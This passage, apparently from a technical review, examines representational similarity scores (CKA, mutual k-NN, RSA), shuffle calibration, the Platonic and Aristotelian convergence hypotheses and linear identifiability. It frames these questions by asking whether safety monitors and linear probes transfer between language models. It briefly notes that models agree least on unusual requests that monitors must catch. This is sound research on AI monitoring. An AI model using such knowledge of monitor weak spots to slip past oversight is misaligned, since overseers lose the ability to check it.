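In both P and Q, the nearest neighbour of every text is the other text on the same topic, so mutual k-NN with k = 1 gives a score of 1, the maximum. But the topics are in a different order in P than in Q, so linear CKA, which equals the squared correlation when each model has one column, is nearly 0.

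P and R both put food at one end and sport at the other, and their CKA is 0.81. But R puts questions next to questions and statements next to statements, so no sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both, and their mutual k-NN score is 0.

A monitor that flags sport when the number is above 15 makes no mistakes on P or R. On Q it misses tennis and flags bread, and shifting, rescaling or flipping Q's numbers would not fix this. In this example, CKA is the better guide to whether the monitor transfers. A monitor that separates questions from statements within a topic would depend on finer distinctions, so neither score suits every monitor.

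Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, built a similar example with 20 points in five classes and scored it with both ordinary RSA and a version that counts only close pairs. When they kept the arrangement within each class but moved the classes around, the close-pair version gave 1.00 and ordinary RSA 0.14. When they kept the classes in place but shuffled the points within each, the close-pair version gave −0.16 and ordinary RSA 0.93. Both versions use the same kind of correlation, so the disagreement must come from which pairs they count.

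*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out a second difference between mutual k-NN and CKA, which is that mutual k-NN ignores how far apart the neighbours are. To separate the two differences, the paper proposes a score that covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores distances. For each model, all n inputs are connected by the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, which form a minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

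But this score also depends heavily on close neighbours. P and Q share four of their seven links, or 0.57, although their overall layouts are unrelated. All four shared links join nearest neighbours. P and R share only three links. A high score therefore doesn't show on its own that two models have similar overall layouts.

### Why wider models look more alike

Raw CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. Suppose both produce pure noise, so that for each of n inputs, the d coordinates are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

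An input's inner product with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. The inner product of two different inputs is a sum of d products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0. Its square averages d. Each model's table of inner products therefore has n entries of about d on the diagonal and roughly n² small entries elsewhere.

In the top half of the CKA formula, the diagonal contributes n × d × d = nd². The other products largely cancel out, because the models are unrelated. In the bottom half, the squared entries of each table add up to about nd² + n²d. Therefore

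CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.8. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a slightly more exact formula for two models of equal width, d / (n + d + 1), but the change makes no practical difference here.

When two models are unrelated, their whole similarity score comes from the diagonal of the similarity matrices, because every input resembles itself in any model. Two unrelated models with a width of 1,024 would score 0.5, while wider ones would score 0.8 on the same inputs, so a researcher who compared small models and then large ones could mistake the rise for convergence. Bringing the wider models' score down to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs.

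The inflation also affects models that are similar. If c is the CKA that two models would have with unlimited inputs, the same calculation gives a raw score of about (d + cn) / (d + n). With n = 1,024 inputs, d = 4,096 dimensions and c = 0.25, the raw score is about 0.85, only 0.05 higher than the 0.80 expected from noise alone.

Real activations usually inflate CKA less than this, because they don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. If most of the variance lies in about 50 directions, then 50 replaces d, and unrelated models score about 0.05. The inflation therefore can't be calculated from a model's width alone.

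This bias can still be severe in real data. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. With magnetic recordings (MEG), raw CKA was the same even when they paired each network activation with the brain response to a random picture. They recommend debiased CKA, which removes the contribution of the diagonal and was zero for the shuffled recordings.

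RSA never uses the diagonal, and its score for unrelated noise stays near zero at any width. But Procrustes similarity rose with width in the simulations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). Average CCA was highest when the width was about equal to the number of inputs and fell beyond that, while SVCCA barely changed.

For mutual k-NN, the chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of inputs, n. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Researchers can keep k and n fixed across comparisons, so the chance level stays the same even when the models differ in width.

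### Why deeper models look more alike

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often score every pair of layers and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B have 32 × 28 = 896. The highest score rises with the number of pairs by chance alone.

If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 896 about 3.2. The inflation therefore grows slowly with the number of scores compared, and even more slowly in real models, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their scores aren't independent.

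How much this matters depends on how widely the chance scores vary. For mutual k-NN with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is roughly 0.001, so even the highest of 896 chance scores would be about 0.013. The effect is larger with fewer inputs. The two problems can also combine for CKA, since the highest score may simply come from the layers whose activations spread over the most directions.

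### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by measuring how high the score gets when the two models' activations are deliberately mismatched. For a comparison of two whole models, the procedure is:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score, T.
2. Put the inputs of the second model in a random order, so that text 1 in the first model is paired with, say, text 507 in the second. Use this order for every layer of the second model.
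3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random orders, at least 200 times.
5. Sort all the scores, including T, and choose a threshold τ that about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom.
6. Calculate the calibrated score, (T − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace it with zero if it is negative.

Shuffling breaks the link between the two models but preserves each model's activations, including their width and how they spread over directions. Any similarity that remains is therefore due to chance, the dimensions of the tables or the search over layers.

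In the earlier example, unrelated models scored 0.80 and the related ones 0.85. With τ at about 0.80, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the models' true similarity. A perfect match still scores 1.

The procedure also gives a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as T, divided by one plus the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005.

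The test has to use the same shuffle for every layer because a model's layers are related. Layers 15 and 16, for example, hold similar activations, so if a random order gives one a high score, it will probably give the other one too. Shuffling each layer separately would break this connection and give the shuffled search many more independent chances at a high score than the real search has. The best shuffled score would then tend to be too high, and the test could miss real similarity.

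Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result causes the opposite error. About 5% of unrelated pairs, or around 45 of 896, pass their own threshold by chance, and the search would pick the highest-scoring of them.

### The synthetic tests

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on unrelated random tables, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while the calibrated score stayed at zero, rising above it in at most about 5% of cases, as intended. The results were similar with random numbers from distributions that have more extreme values than the normal distribution.

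They then gave the two tables a common signal and added increasing amounts of noise. The method detected the signal more often as the signal grew stronger, so it doesn't just push every score to zero. Raw scores stayed around 0.4–0.6 even when the noise completely hid the signal, whereas calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. For CKA, the calibrated scores closely matched those from the debiased version that Murphy and colleagues recommend. Shuffling also works for scores that have no debiased version, and for the highest of many scores.

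A test of the correction for depth used pairs of random models with 2 to 128 layers and eight times as many dimensions as inputs. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. The calibrated score stayed flat, but it rose when each pair of layers was calibrated separately. The layers in these models were independent of one another, unlike those of a real transformer, so the test doesn't show how much using the same shuffle for all layers matters in practice.

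A test on real image models supports the correction for width. When models that differed only in width were compared on 1,024 images, the threshold τ rose with their combined width (correlation 0.88). Calibrating the comparisons behind the Platonic hypothesis removes most of the apparent convergence in CKA but leaves the trend in mutual k-NN.

### Shared relations that survive calibration

A calibrated score above zero is evidence that the two models are related, but the relation may be trivial. For example, both models' averaged vectors may mostly reflect text length. Many models give the marker at the start of a text a very long vector, which is the same in every text because no token comes before it. Averaging over tokens divides this vector by the number of tokens. If its length is 1,000 and all other vectors have length 1, it contributes 20 to the average of a 50-token text and 10 to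 that of a 100-token text, while all the other tokens together contribute less than 1.

The averages would then mainly reflect text length. Two models with nothing else in common could have a CKA close to 1, and calibration wouldn't lower it much, because shuffling pairs long texts with short ones and destroys the match in length. Researchers can avoid this problem when they prepare the activations. Wu and Khosla leave special tokens out of the average, and Huh and colleagues cap unusually large values.

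Other trivial relations are harder to remove. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that in most language models, the dissimilarity between words correlated with how common the words are, and in GPT-2 it correlated with word length and spelling.

Topic alone can greatly raise even a mutual k-NN score. Suppose 1,000 texts cover ten topics equally, and two models group them by topic but arrange the texts within each topic at random. In each model, a text's ten nearest neighbours then all come from the 99 others on its topic, so the expected score is 10/99, or about 0.10. That is ten times the ordinary chance level, and nearly all of it would still count as real similarity after calibration.

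Even untrained networks can score as similar because of their inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, added so much noise to the weights of an image network that the result was effectively random. The first layers of two such networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned copy. This is probably because images that look alike produce similar activations in almost any network. They used only 20 images, so the inflation from width may have contributed too. After they subtracted the part of each model's similarities between images that could be predicted from the raw images, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

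Gröger and colleagues also gave the same inputs to unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA between the networks stayed at zero. But those inputs were random numbers, which have little similarity structure to carry over into the networks' representations. Ordinary text has a great deal, so this result doesn't rule out the problem for language models.

One remedy is to restrict the shuffle. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) shuffles words only among others of the same length to control for word length. Similarly, a researcher could shuffle texts only within their topic. In the example with ten topics, the shuffled scores would then also be about 0.10, and the calibrated score would be close to zero.

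Another remedy is to choose inputs that hold the trivial relation fixed. Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models on sentences from many contexts and on groups of sentences, each drawn from a single context. Average RSA was 0.48 for the varied sentences and 0.46 within the single-context groups, so differences in context can't explain most of the agreement between those models.

Which relations count as trivial depends on what the comparison is for. A monitor that flags requests about explosives uses topic as part of its signal, so shuffling within topics would remove similarity that the monitor relies on.

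## Are capable models converging on one representation, as the Platonic hypothesis says?

The best-known use of similarity scores is to argue that neural networks of every kind become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. Photographs and texts are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will arrive at the same statistical model of the world they depict.

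If capable models are converging on one representation, moving a monitor between two of them would mostly require finding the right layer and rotation. But most of the evidence compares image models with language models, and tests in 2026 showed that it supports a narrower claim.

### Three pressures towards convergence

One reason to expect convergence is that capable models must handle many tasks. A network that only has to tell day from night can use brightness, the colour of the sky or whether the street lamps are on. If it must also name animals, read signs and judge distances, fewer internal representations will work. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet involves a great many tasks, so few representations should work for language models.

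The second pressure is capacity. If some representation is best for all these tasks, two large networks can both get close to it, while two small ones may each miss it in a different way. But a large network can also fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. The third pressure, a bias towards simple solutions, counters this. It appears in training even when nobody builds it in, and Huh and colleagues suggest that it grows with a network's size.

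These reasons make convergence plausible but don't show how far it goes. All three depend on task performance, and rotating a network's vectors doesn't change its performance, so they don't favor one set of coordinates over another. The simplest solution may also depend on the architecture.

### What the networks would converge on

To make the end point precise, Huh and colleagues described an idealised world. It consists of a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one photograph and exactly one word, which no other event shares. A network sees two observations and has to judge whether they come from nearby moments or from random ones. It does best when the inner product of their two vectors equals, up to a constant,

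PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often a and b occur close together than they would by chance. Suppose rain makes up 10% of events and umbrellas 5%, and the two appear together in 4% of nearby pairs. They would appear together in only 0.5% of pairs by chance, so they co-occur eight times as often, and their PMI is log 8, or about 2.1.

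These frequencies are the same whether someone records the events as photographs or as words. So a network trained on the photographs and one trained on the words learn the same inner products up to a constant, and the distance between any two events' vectors is the same in both networks. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances differ only by a shift and a rotation or reflection. In this world, that simple map converts one network's coordinates into the other's, which is a much closer match than having the same content.

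The result depends on both networks having the same training objective. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied a finite version of this world with two common contrastive objectives. As the training data grow, a squared distance of D in one network approaches

2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the other, where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 0.79 and 1.26. The order of the distances is the same in both networks, but their proportions are not. Even the order took a great deal of data to emerge. In simulations with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of networks agreed on it after 270 million examples, and 94 did after 17 billion.

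*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) describes a newer proof by Balestriero and LeCun for networks that learn to predict one observation's vector from another's. Two such networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even from different kinds of data, if each training pair is two independent observations of the same scene. Language models instead learn to predict the next token. Balestriero and LeCun regard this as a version of the same task with poor pairs, so their guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary language models.

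In a limited check on real data, Huh and colleagues counted how often colours occur near each other in small photographs and built a representation from the counts. It resembled the layout of colours in both language models' representations of colour words and human perception.

### The original evidence and its limits

The first experiment compared the representations of 78 image models. Models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks were more alike, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

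Huh and colleagues gave language models 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and gave image models the matching pictures. They scored every pair of layers by mutual k-NN with ten neighbours and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched the image models' nearest neighbours among the pictures, although the language model had not been trained on pictures.

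But the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of a caption's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its picture, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, that CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, scores only 0.20 on the same set, so part of the gap must come from the captions or the scoring method.

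Huh and colleagues conceded several other limits. The idealised world requires a one-to-one match between pictures and words, but words can't fully describe a solar eclipse, nor can a photograph convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases they proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment rises only up to a cap set by the information the two inputs share. More detailed captions gave higher alignment scores, which is consistent with this version. They also expected less convergence among systems built for one narrow purpose, and saw little convergence so far in robotics.

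A concession in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" that is more important for language models is that models may grow alike for social reasons, because researchers tend to copy designs that work and often aim for human-like behaviour. Llama, Qwen and Gemma have similar architectures and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which would be enough to explain a high similarity between them.

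### The Aristotelian revision

Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision-language comparison on 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores by shuffling. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual k-NN it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

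Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs they represent as close together, and named it after Plato's student Aristotle. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. Sufficiently large video models showed the same pattern.

The revision weakens the original evidence less than it may seem to. Huh and colleagues relied on mutual k-NN, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had already called the trend in CKA very weak. But the revision does remove support for the idealised result, in which all distances match.

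Shi and colleagues dispute even the loss of the CKA trend, because the chance level of CKA differs between layers, so the best real match and the highest chance score can come from different layers. Suppose the middle layers of two models score 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and the late layers score 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. The calibrated score uses the highest real score, 0.50, and the highest chance score, about 0.40, which gives (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.17. In a larger model, the middle layers reach 0.55, but the chance level of the late layers rises to 0.50, so the calibrated score drops to 0.10. Yet when the middle layers are calibrated on their own, their score rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

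This seems to happen in practice. When Shi and colleagues calibrated the highest CKA score across layers, its correlation with model size fell from 0.89 to about zero in the BLOOMZ family and from 0.68 to −0.85 in the first Llama family. When they compared only the middle or last layers, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that whether overall geometry converges remains an open question.

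Their data give little support to either side, though. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Skipping the preparatory step of capping unusually large values also turned the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer from strongly positive to strongly negative, for both mutual k-NN and CKA.

Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why neighbours might match across models even when overall geometry does not. They treat an input's vector as the sum of directions for its few attributes, plus noise. A photograph of a zebra might combine directions for "animal", "stripes" and "grass". Two inputs that share many attributes have a large inner product in any good model. If two inputs share none, their inner product depends on how the model arranges its directions, which varies between models.

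On this account, noise should shrink as a model trains on more examples. The researchers found evidence of this in English words: language models and text-embedding models agreed more on the neighbours of common words than of rare ones. The pattern suggested that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. If the same holds for whole requests, models will agree least on unusual requests, which are often the ones a monitor has to catch.

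### Relations without distances

You et al. used their spanning-tree score to test whether models agree only on close neighbours. On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap was always above chance after calibration. It generally rose with model size and correlated with mutual k-NN at 0.968. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally.

The global half of that conclusion is weakly supported, because most of the overlap comes from nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language trees connect an input to its nearest neighbour. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, match more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but it is unclear whether this improves with model size.

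You and colleagues then required distances to match as well. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)| / τ),

after putting both models on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter:

| τ | Weight of a link whose length differs by 10% | Mutual k-NN retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
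| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6% | 6% |

The drop to 6% is less dramatic than it sounds, because at that setting even a 10% mismatch counts as almost total disagreement. The rise in agreement with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more telling. Larger models agree more on which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more on the distances between inputs.

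Real models differ in the order of their distances as well as the sizes, unlike the two objectives in the idealised world, where each set of distances is a stretched version of the other. Shi and colleagues compared the squared distances in 136 pairs of real models. After the best straight-line fit between the two sets, allowing any other order-preserving curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch.

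### Ten neighbours among 15 million

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car are the nearest 1%, and they may share little with it beyond being vehicles. In a collection of millions, an image model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same type of car, so the two sets of neighbours no longer match even though both are sensible.

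Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours in ever larger collections, up to 15 million image-caption pairs. For Meta's image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mutual k-NN with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, which is below one in a million, but pairs of models of the same kind kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, the vision-language score held steady.

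Koepke and colleagues and Gröger and colleagues differ over how much agreement between models counts as convergence, not over any measurement. "Local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis meant the nearest 1% of a small sample, and both teams find agreement at that grain. Shi and colleagues also attribute the fall in scores at least partly to the finer grain. In their test, a collection 64 times as large cut the score by a factor of about 11 for vision-language pairs and a little over 2 for pairs of image models. It made almost no difference for copies of one small language model trained from different random starts. Koepke and colleagues hold that a single shared representation would have to match at every grain, which seems right if "converging" refers to the end point that Huh and colleagues described.

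Another of their results is weaker evidence about the models. They used data with 11 captions for each picture, or 12 pictures for each caption, and scores fell as they added more captions or pictures. When several pictures are made from one caption, each picture's nearest neighbours are the others in that set, but the caption has no similar near-duplicates. Koepke and colleagues themselves regard this as a flaw in the test.

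To find out which structure the two kinds of model have in common, they used 50,000 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, for which Google's Gemini wrote captions of up to 500 words. They compared the agreement between image and language models with the agreement between two image models:

| Score | Vision-language agreement as a share of agreement between image models |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 83–92% |
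| RSA between category averages | about 84% |
| RSA within a single category | 77–85% |
| RSA over all pictures | 51–58% |

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. CKA supports this, because a few large directions dominate it. The within-category result fits this conclusion less well, because the models agree nearly as well within categories as between them. Much of the mismatch may lie in how pictures from different categories relate.

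### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend continues in stronger models. They measured 55 language models on the original 1,024 captions, fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study and extended it to the stronger ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, alignment had levelled off, and the line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

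Herbst and colleagues suspected the captions, since those on Wikipedia are short and often describe little of what the picture shows. They compared 21 language models with the image model DINOv3 on several datasets and correlated alignment with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, which has less to do with what things look like.

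The studies do disagree about whether the trend continues, but less than it appears. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across old and new models, including the BLOOMZ family from the original study. That correlation would still be positive if alignment rose among the early models and then levelled off. Settling the question would require repeating Koepke and colleagues' extrapolation test with the better captions and with models from 2026.

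Kutlu also starts from captions, but asks how convergence should be measured, not whether it occurs. Each caption reflects one person's choice of what to mention, and a language model's vector partly reflects that choice. This noise lowers the measured alignment. If a caption's noise is independent of the picture, then

observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability,

where reliability is 1 if a model gives every description of a scene the same vector. With a corrected CKA of 0.65, an image reliability of 1 and a text reliability of 0.5, the observed CKA is only 0.33.

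Kutlu estimated these factors from 3,200 pictures with five captions each. Text reliability ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. Outside the BLOOM family, which scored lower throughout, observed CKA ranged from 0.27 to 0.52, while corrected CKA ranged only from 0.64 to 0.67. In the Pythia family, larger models had lower observed alignment, largely because their vectors depended more on the particular caption. With single captions, this would have looked like divergence. After correction, the language models were nearly as close to the main image model as the most similar image model from another family. The difference was 0.058, too close to Kutlu's preset margin of 0.05 to establish whether there was a real gap.

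CKA is also the most lenient score in the ImageNet table, so these results are consistent. Better captions bring vision and language representations close together in their main directions of variation. But in the ImageNet experiment, lengthening captions beyond 100–250 words didn't help further, and vision and language models agreed on the full ordering of distances much less than two image models did.

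### Differences that scale may not remove

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the gap comes from the data and will therefore persist however large models become. An image model can represent two pictures almost identically when their captions differ, and differently when their captions are almost identical. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97.

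They also prove that a linear map can carry every concept's vector in one model to its vector in the other exactly when every linear relation in the first model also holds in the second. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the image model, the same must be true in the language model. They tested this with 15,455 analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to woman", using photographs of each concept for the image models. Language models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%.

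The theorem is about exact relations, but real vectors satisfy them only roughly. The test covered 746 concepts. If a model's vectors have more coordinates than that, they will usually satisfy no exact relation, so some linear map will fit all of them. In practice the map has to work on new concepts, and it may be useless for those.

Their next experiment does test new concepts. They joined an image model to a language model with a trained adapter, and removed every example of certain objects, such as pizzas and umbrellas, from the adapter's training data. The image model could recognise these objects, and the language model could use their names. If the two models were organised alike, an adapter trained on other objects should have connected these too. In a small captioning model, the adapter did so for 1.2% of pictures, compared with 84% when its training data included the objects. In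 a model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%.

The larger model did better, though its set-up differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that the problem persists with scale. The claim that it does persist rests on the argument that an adapter can't recover missing information, such as the shade of something a caption only calls "green". Huh and colleagues had conceded this limit when they proposed a cap on alignment, but left open whether the cap matters in practice. Gideoni and colleagues argue that it does. They reject only the strong version of the hypothesis, in which the representations become equivalent, and think partial alignment is likely.

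Some philosophers object to the hypothesis on other grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align, but argues that the Platonic reading is unmotivated because the events in the idealised world are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both with horses and with cows seen in the dark, it might stand for "horse" or for "horse or cow in the dark", and correlations alone can't decide which. Two models could match perfectly and leave that question open. This hardly matters for a monitor, which needs the models' representations to match but doesn't need a theory of what they represent.

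### Two language models

Two language models that read the same sentence receive the same information, so the argument about lossy captions doesn't apply to them. Their representations are also much more alike than those of a language model and a vision model. On the Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found a mutual k-NN of at most 0.143 between DINOv3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but about 0.5 between Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, Nvidia's text-embedding model. Within single ImageNet categories, Koepke and colleagues found RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models from different families.

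Kutlu warns that comparisons of this kind overstate similarity, because two models that read the same caption also share its wording. The objection is fair when asking whether both models have learned the same facts about the world. But a monitor moved between models would read the same prompts in both, so a similarity measure that includes wording is more relevant to it. Even high similarity wouldn't be enough to show that a monitor would work in both models, because their nearest neighbours can match perfectly while a linear probe fails to transfer. None of these studies transferred a classifier from one language model to another.

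The Platonic hypothesis also does not concern the order of processing. Its main evidence is the highest similarity score between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Listing one model's layers in reverse would not change that score, so two models that do the same work in opposite orders could still score high.

The full grids of layer-by-layer scores contain more information, and Herbst and colleagues published several. Between image models, the high scores form three broad blocks along the diagonal, as they would if the models shared stages: early layers match early ones, and late layers match late ones. Image and language models match mainly in later layers. Between Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, scores are around 0.5 across many combinations of early and middle layers, so it is hard to tell from the score alone which layers correspond.

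## Must two models that predict alike also represent alike?

A similarity score describes only the models someone has compared. Identifiability theory instead studies how much of a model's internal state its outputs determine. If two language models give exactly the same probabilities, then under mild conditions a linear map converts one model's last-layer vectors into the other's, and a linear probe transfers perfectly. But real models' predictions match only roughly, which guarantees much less.

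### The theorem for the last layer

Let f(x) be the vector that the unembedding matrix receives for a text x, after the last layer and the final normalisation. The matrix holds an output vector g(y) for each token y, and the token's score is the inner product of the two vectors. After the softmax,

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen all have this form. Gemma 2 differs slightly because it squashes the scores into a fixed range before the softmax.

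*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a short proof for models of this kind. Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same width m, gives each token the same probability as the first does after every text.

1. For any two tokens y and z, the logarithm of p(y | x) / p(z | x) is (g(y) − g(z)) · f(x), because the softmax's normalising sum cancels. The probabilities are equal in both models, so (g(y) − g(z)) · f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(z)) · f′(x).
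2. Choose m pairs of tokens and stack their differences as the rows of two square matrices, L and L′. Then L f(x) = L′ f′(x).
3. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = A f′(x), where A = L⁻¹L′ is invertible too.

Neither L nor L′ depends on the text, so the same A works for every text.

Here is a case with two dimensions and three tokens:

| Token | Output vector in model U | Output vector in model V |
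|---|---|---|
| "yes" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| "no" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "maybe" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If a text has the vector (a, b) in V, the three scores are a + b, b and 0. U gives the same scores only if its vector is (a + b, b). This map is linear but not a rotation. Two texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in V are 90 degrees apart, but in U they are at (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Models with identical predictions can therefore have different angles, distances and nearest neighbours among the same texts. Of the main similarity scores, only CCA is guaranteed to be perfect for such models.

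This doesn't change the scores a linear probe can give. If a probe on U subtracts the second number from the first, its score is (a + b) − b = a, so a probe on V that uses only the first number gives the same score for every text. In general, weights w on one model become Aᵀw on the other. Since the scores are the same, the monitor's threshold and error rates also stay the same.

### How real pairs break the conditions

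The condition that L and L′ are invertible, known as diversity, is the easiest to meet. It requires at least m + 1 tokens whose output vectors differ in m independent directions. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions, so even random output vectors would almost certainly meet the condition. But output vectors may differ very little in some directions, in which case inverting L greatly magnifies any small mismatch between the models' predictions.

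The theorem also requires equal widths, so it doesn't apply to the pair Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes both this condition and the diversity condition. Predictions depend only on the part of f(x) that the output vectors can pick up. Suppose someone adds a third number to every vector in model U, and that number is zero in every output vector. The third number in f(x) then has no effect on any prediction, so it could be any function of the text, however complicated. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models of any widths give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of f(x) that affect predictions.

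Some linear properties therefore hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, a linear probe on one model's vector for a text might give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would assign after reading the text and the question "Is the text written in English?". If so, such a probe exists for every equivalent model, but only if the first probe relies on the part of the vector that affects predictions. A probe that relied on U's third number might have no counterpart in any other model.

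Different tokenizers are a harder obstacle, because the proof compares the probabilities that two models give the same tokens. Marconato and colleagues suspect that a version of their theorem holds for the tokens two vocabularies share, but have not proved it.

The remaining condition is that the two models' predictions match exactly. Two models trained on the same distribution of text would both learn it exactly, and so make the same predictions, if they had unlimited capacity, data and training. Llama and Qwen are trained on different collections of text, so their predictions would differ even after perfect training. Marconato and colleagues add that a model with a softmax output can't exactly match the distribution of real text, because softmax never gives a token zero probability and some sequences never occur in real text.

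Trained models do show some of the expected pattern. Roeder and colleagues compared the four sizes of GPT-2, which share a vocabulary but not a width, on about 2,000 sentences. Measured by SVCCA, the models' last layers were more alike than any of the three earlier layers tested. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, fitted maps between two copies of Pythia 160M that differed only in their random start. The best linear map left an average error of 13% of the greatest distance between any two vectors, compared with 15% for the best rotation with rescaling, so allowing any linear map improved the fit only a little. The 13% error is also substantial, because most pairs of vectors are closer together than the greatest distance, although Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call the linear match excellent.

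### Small differences in prediction, large differences inside

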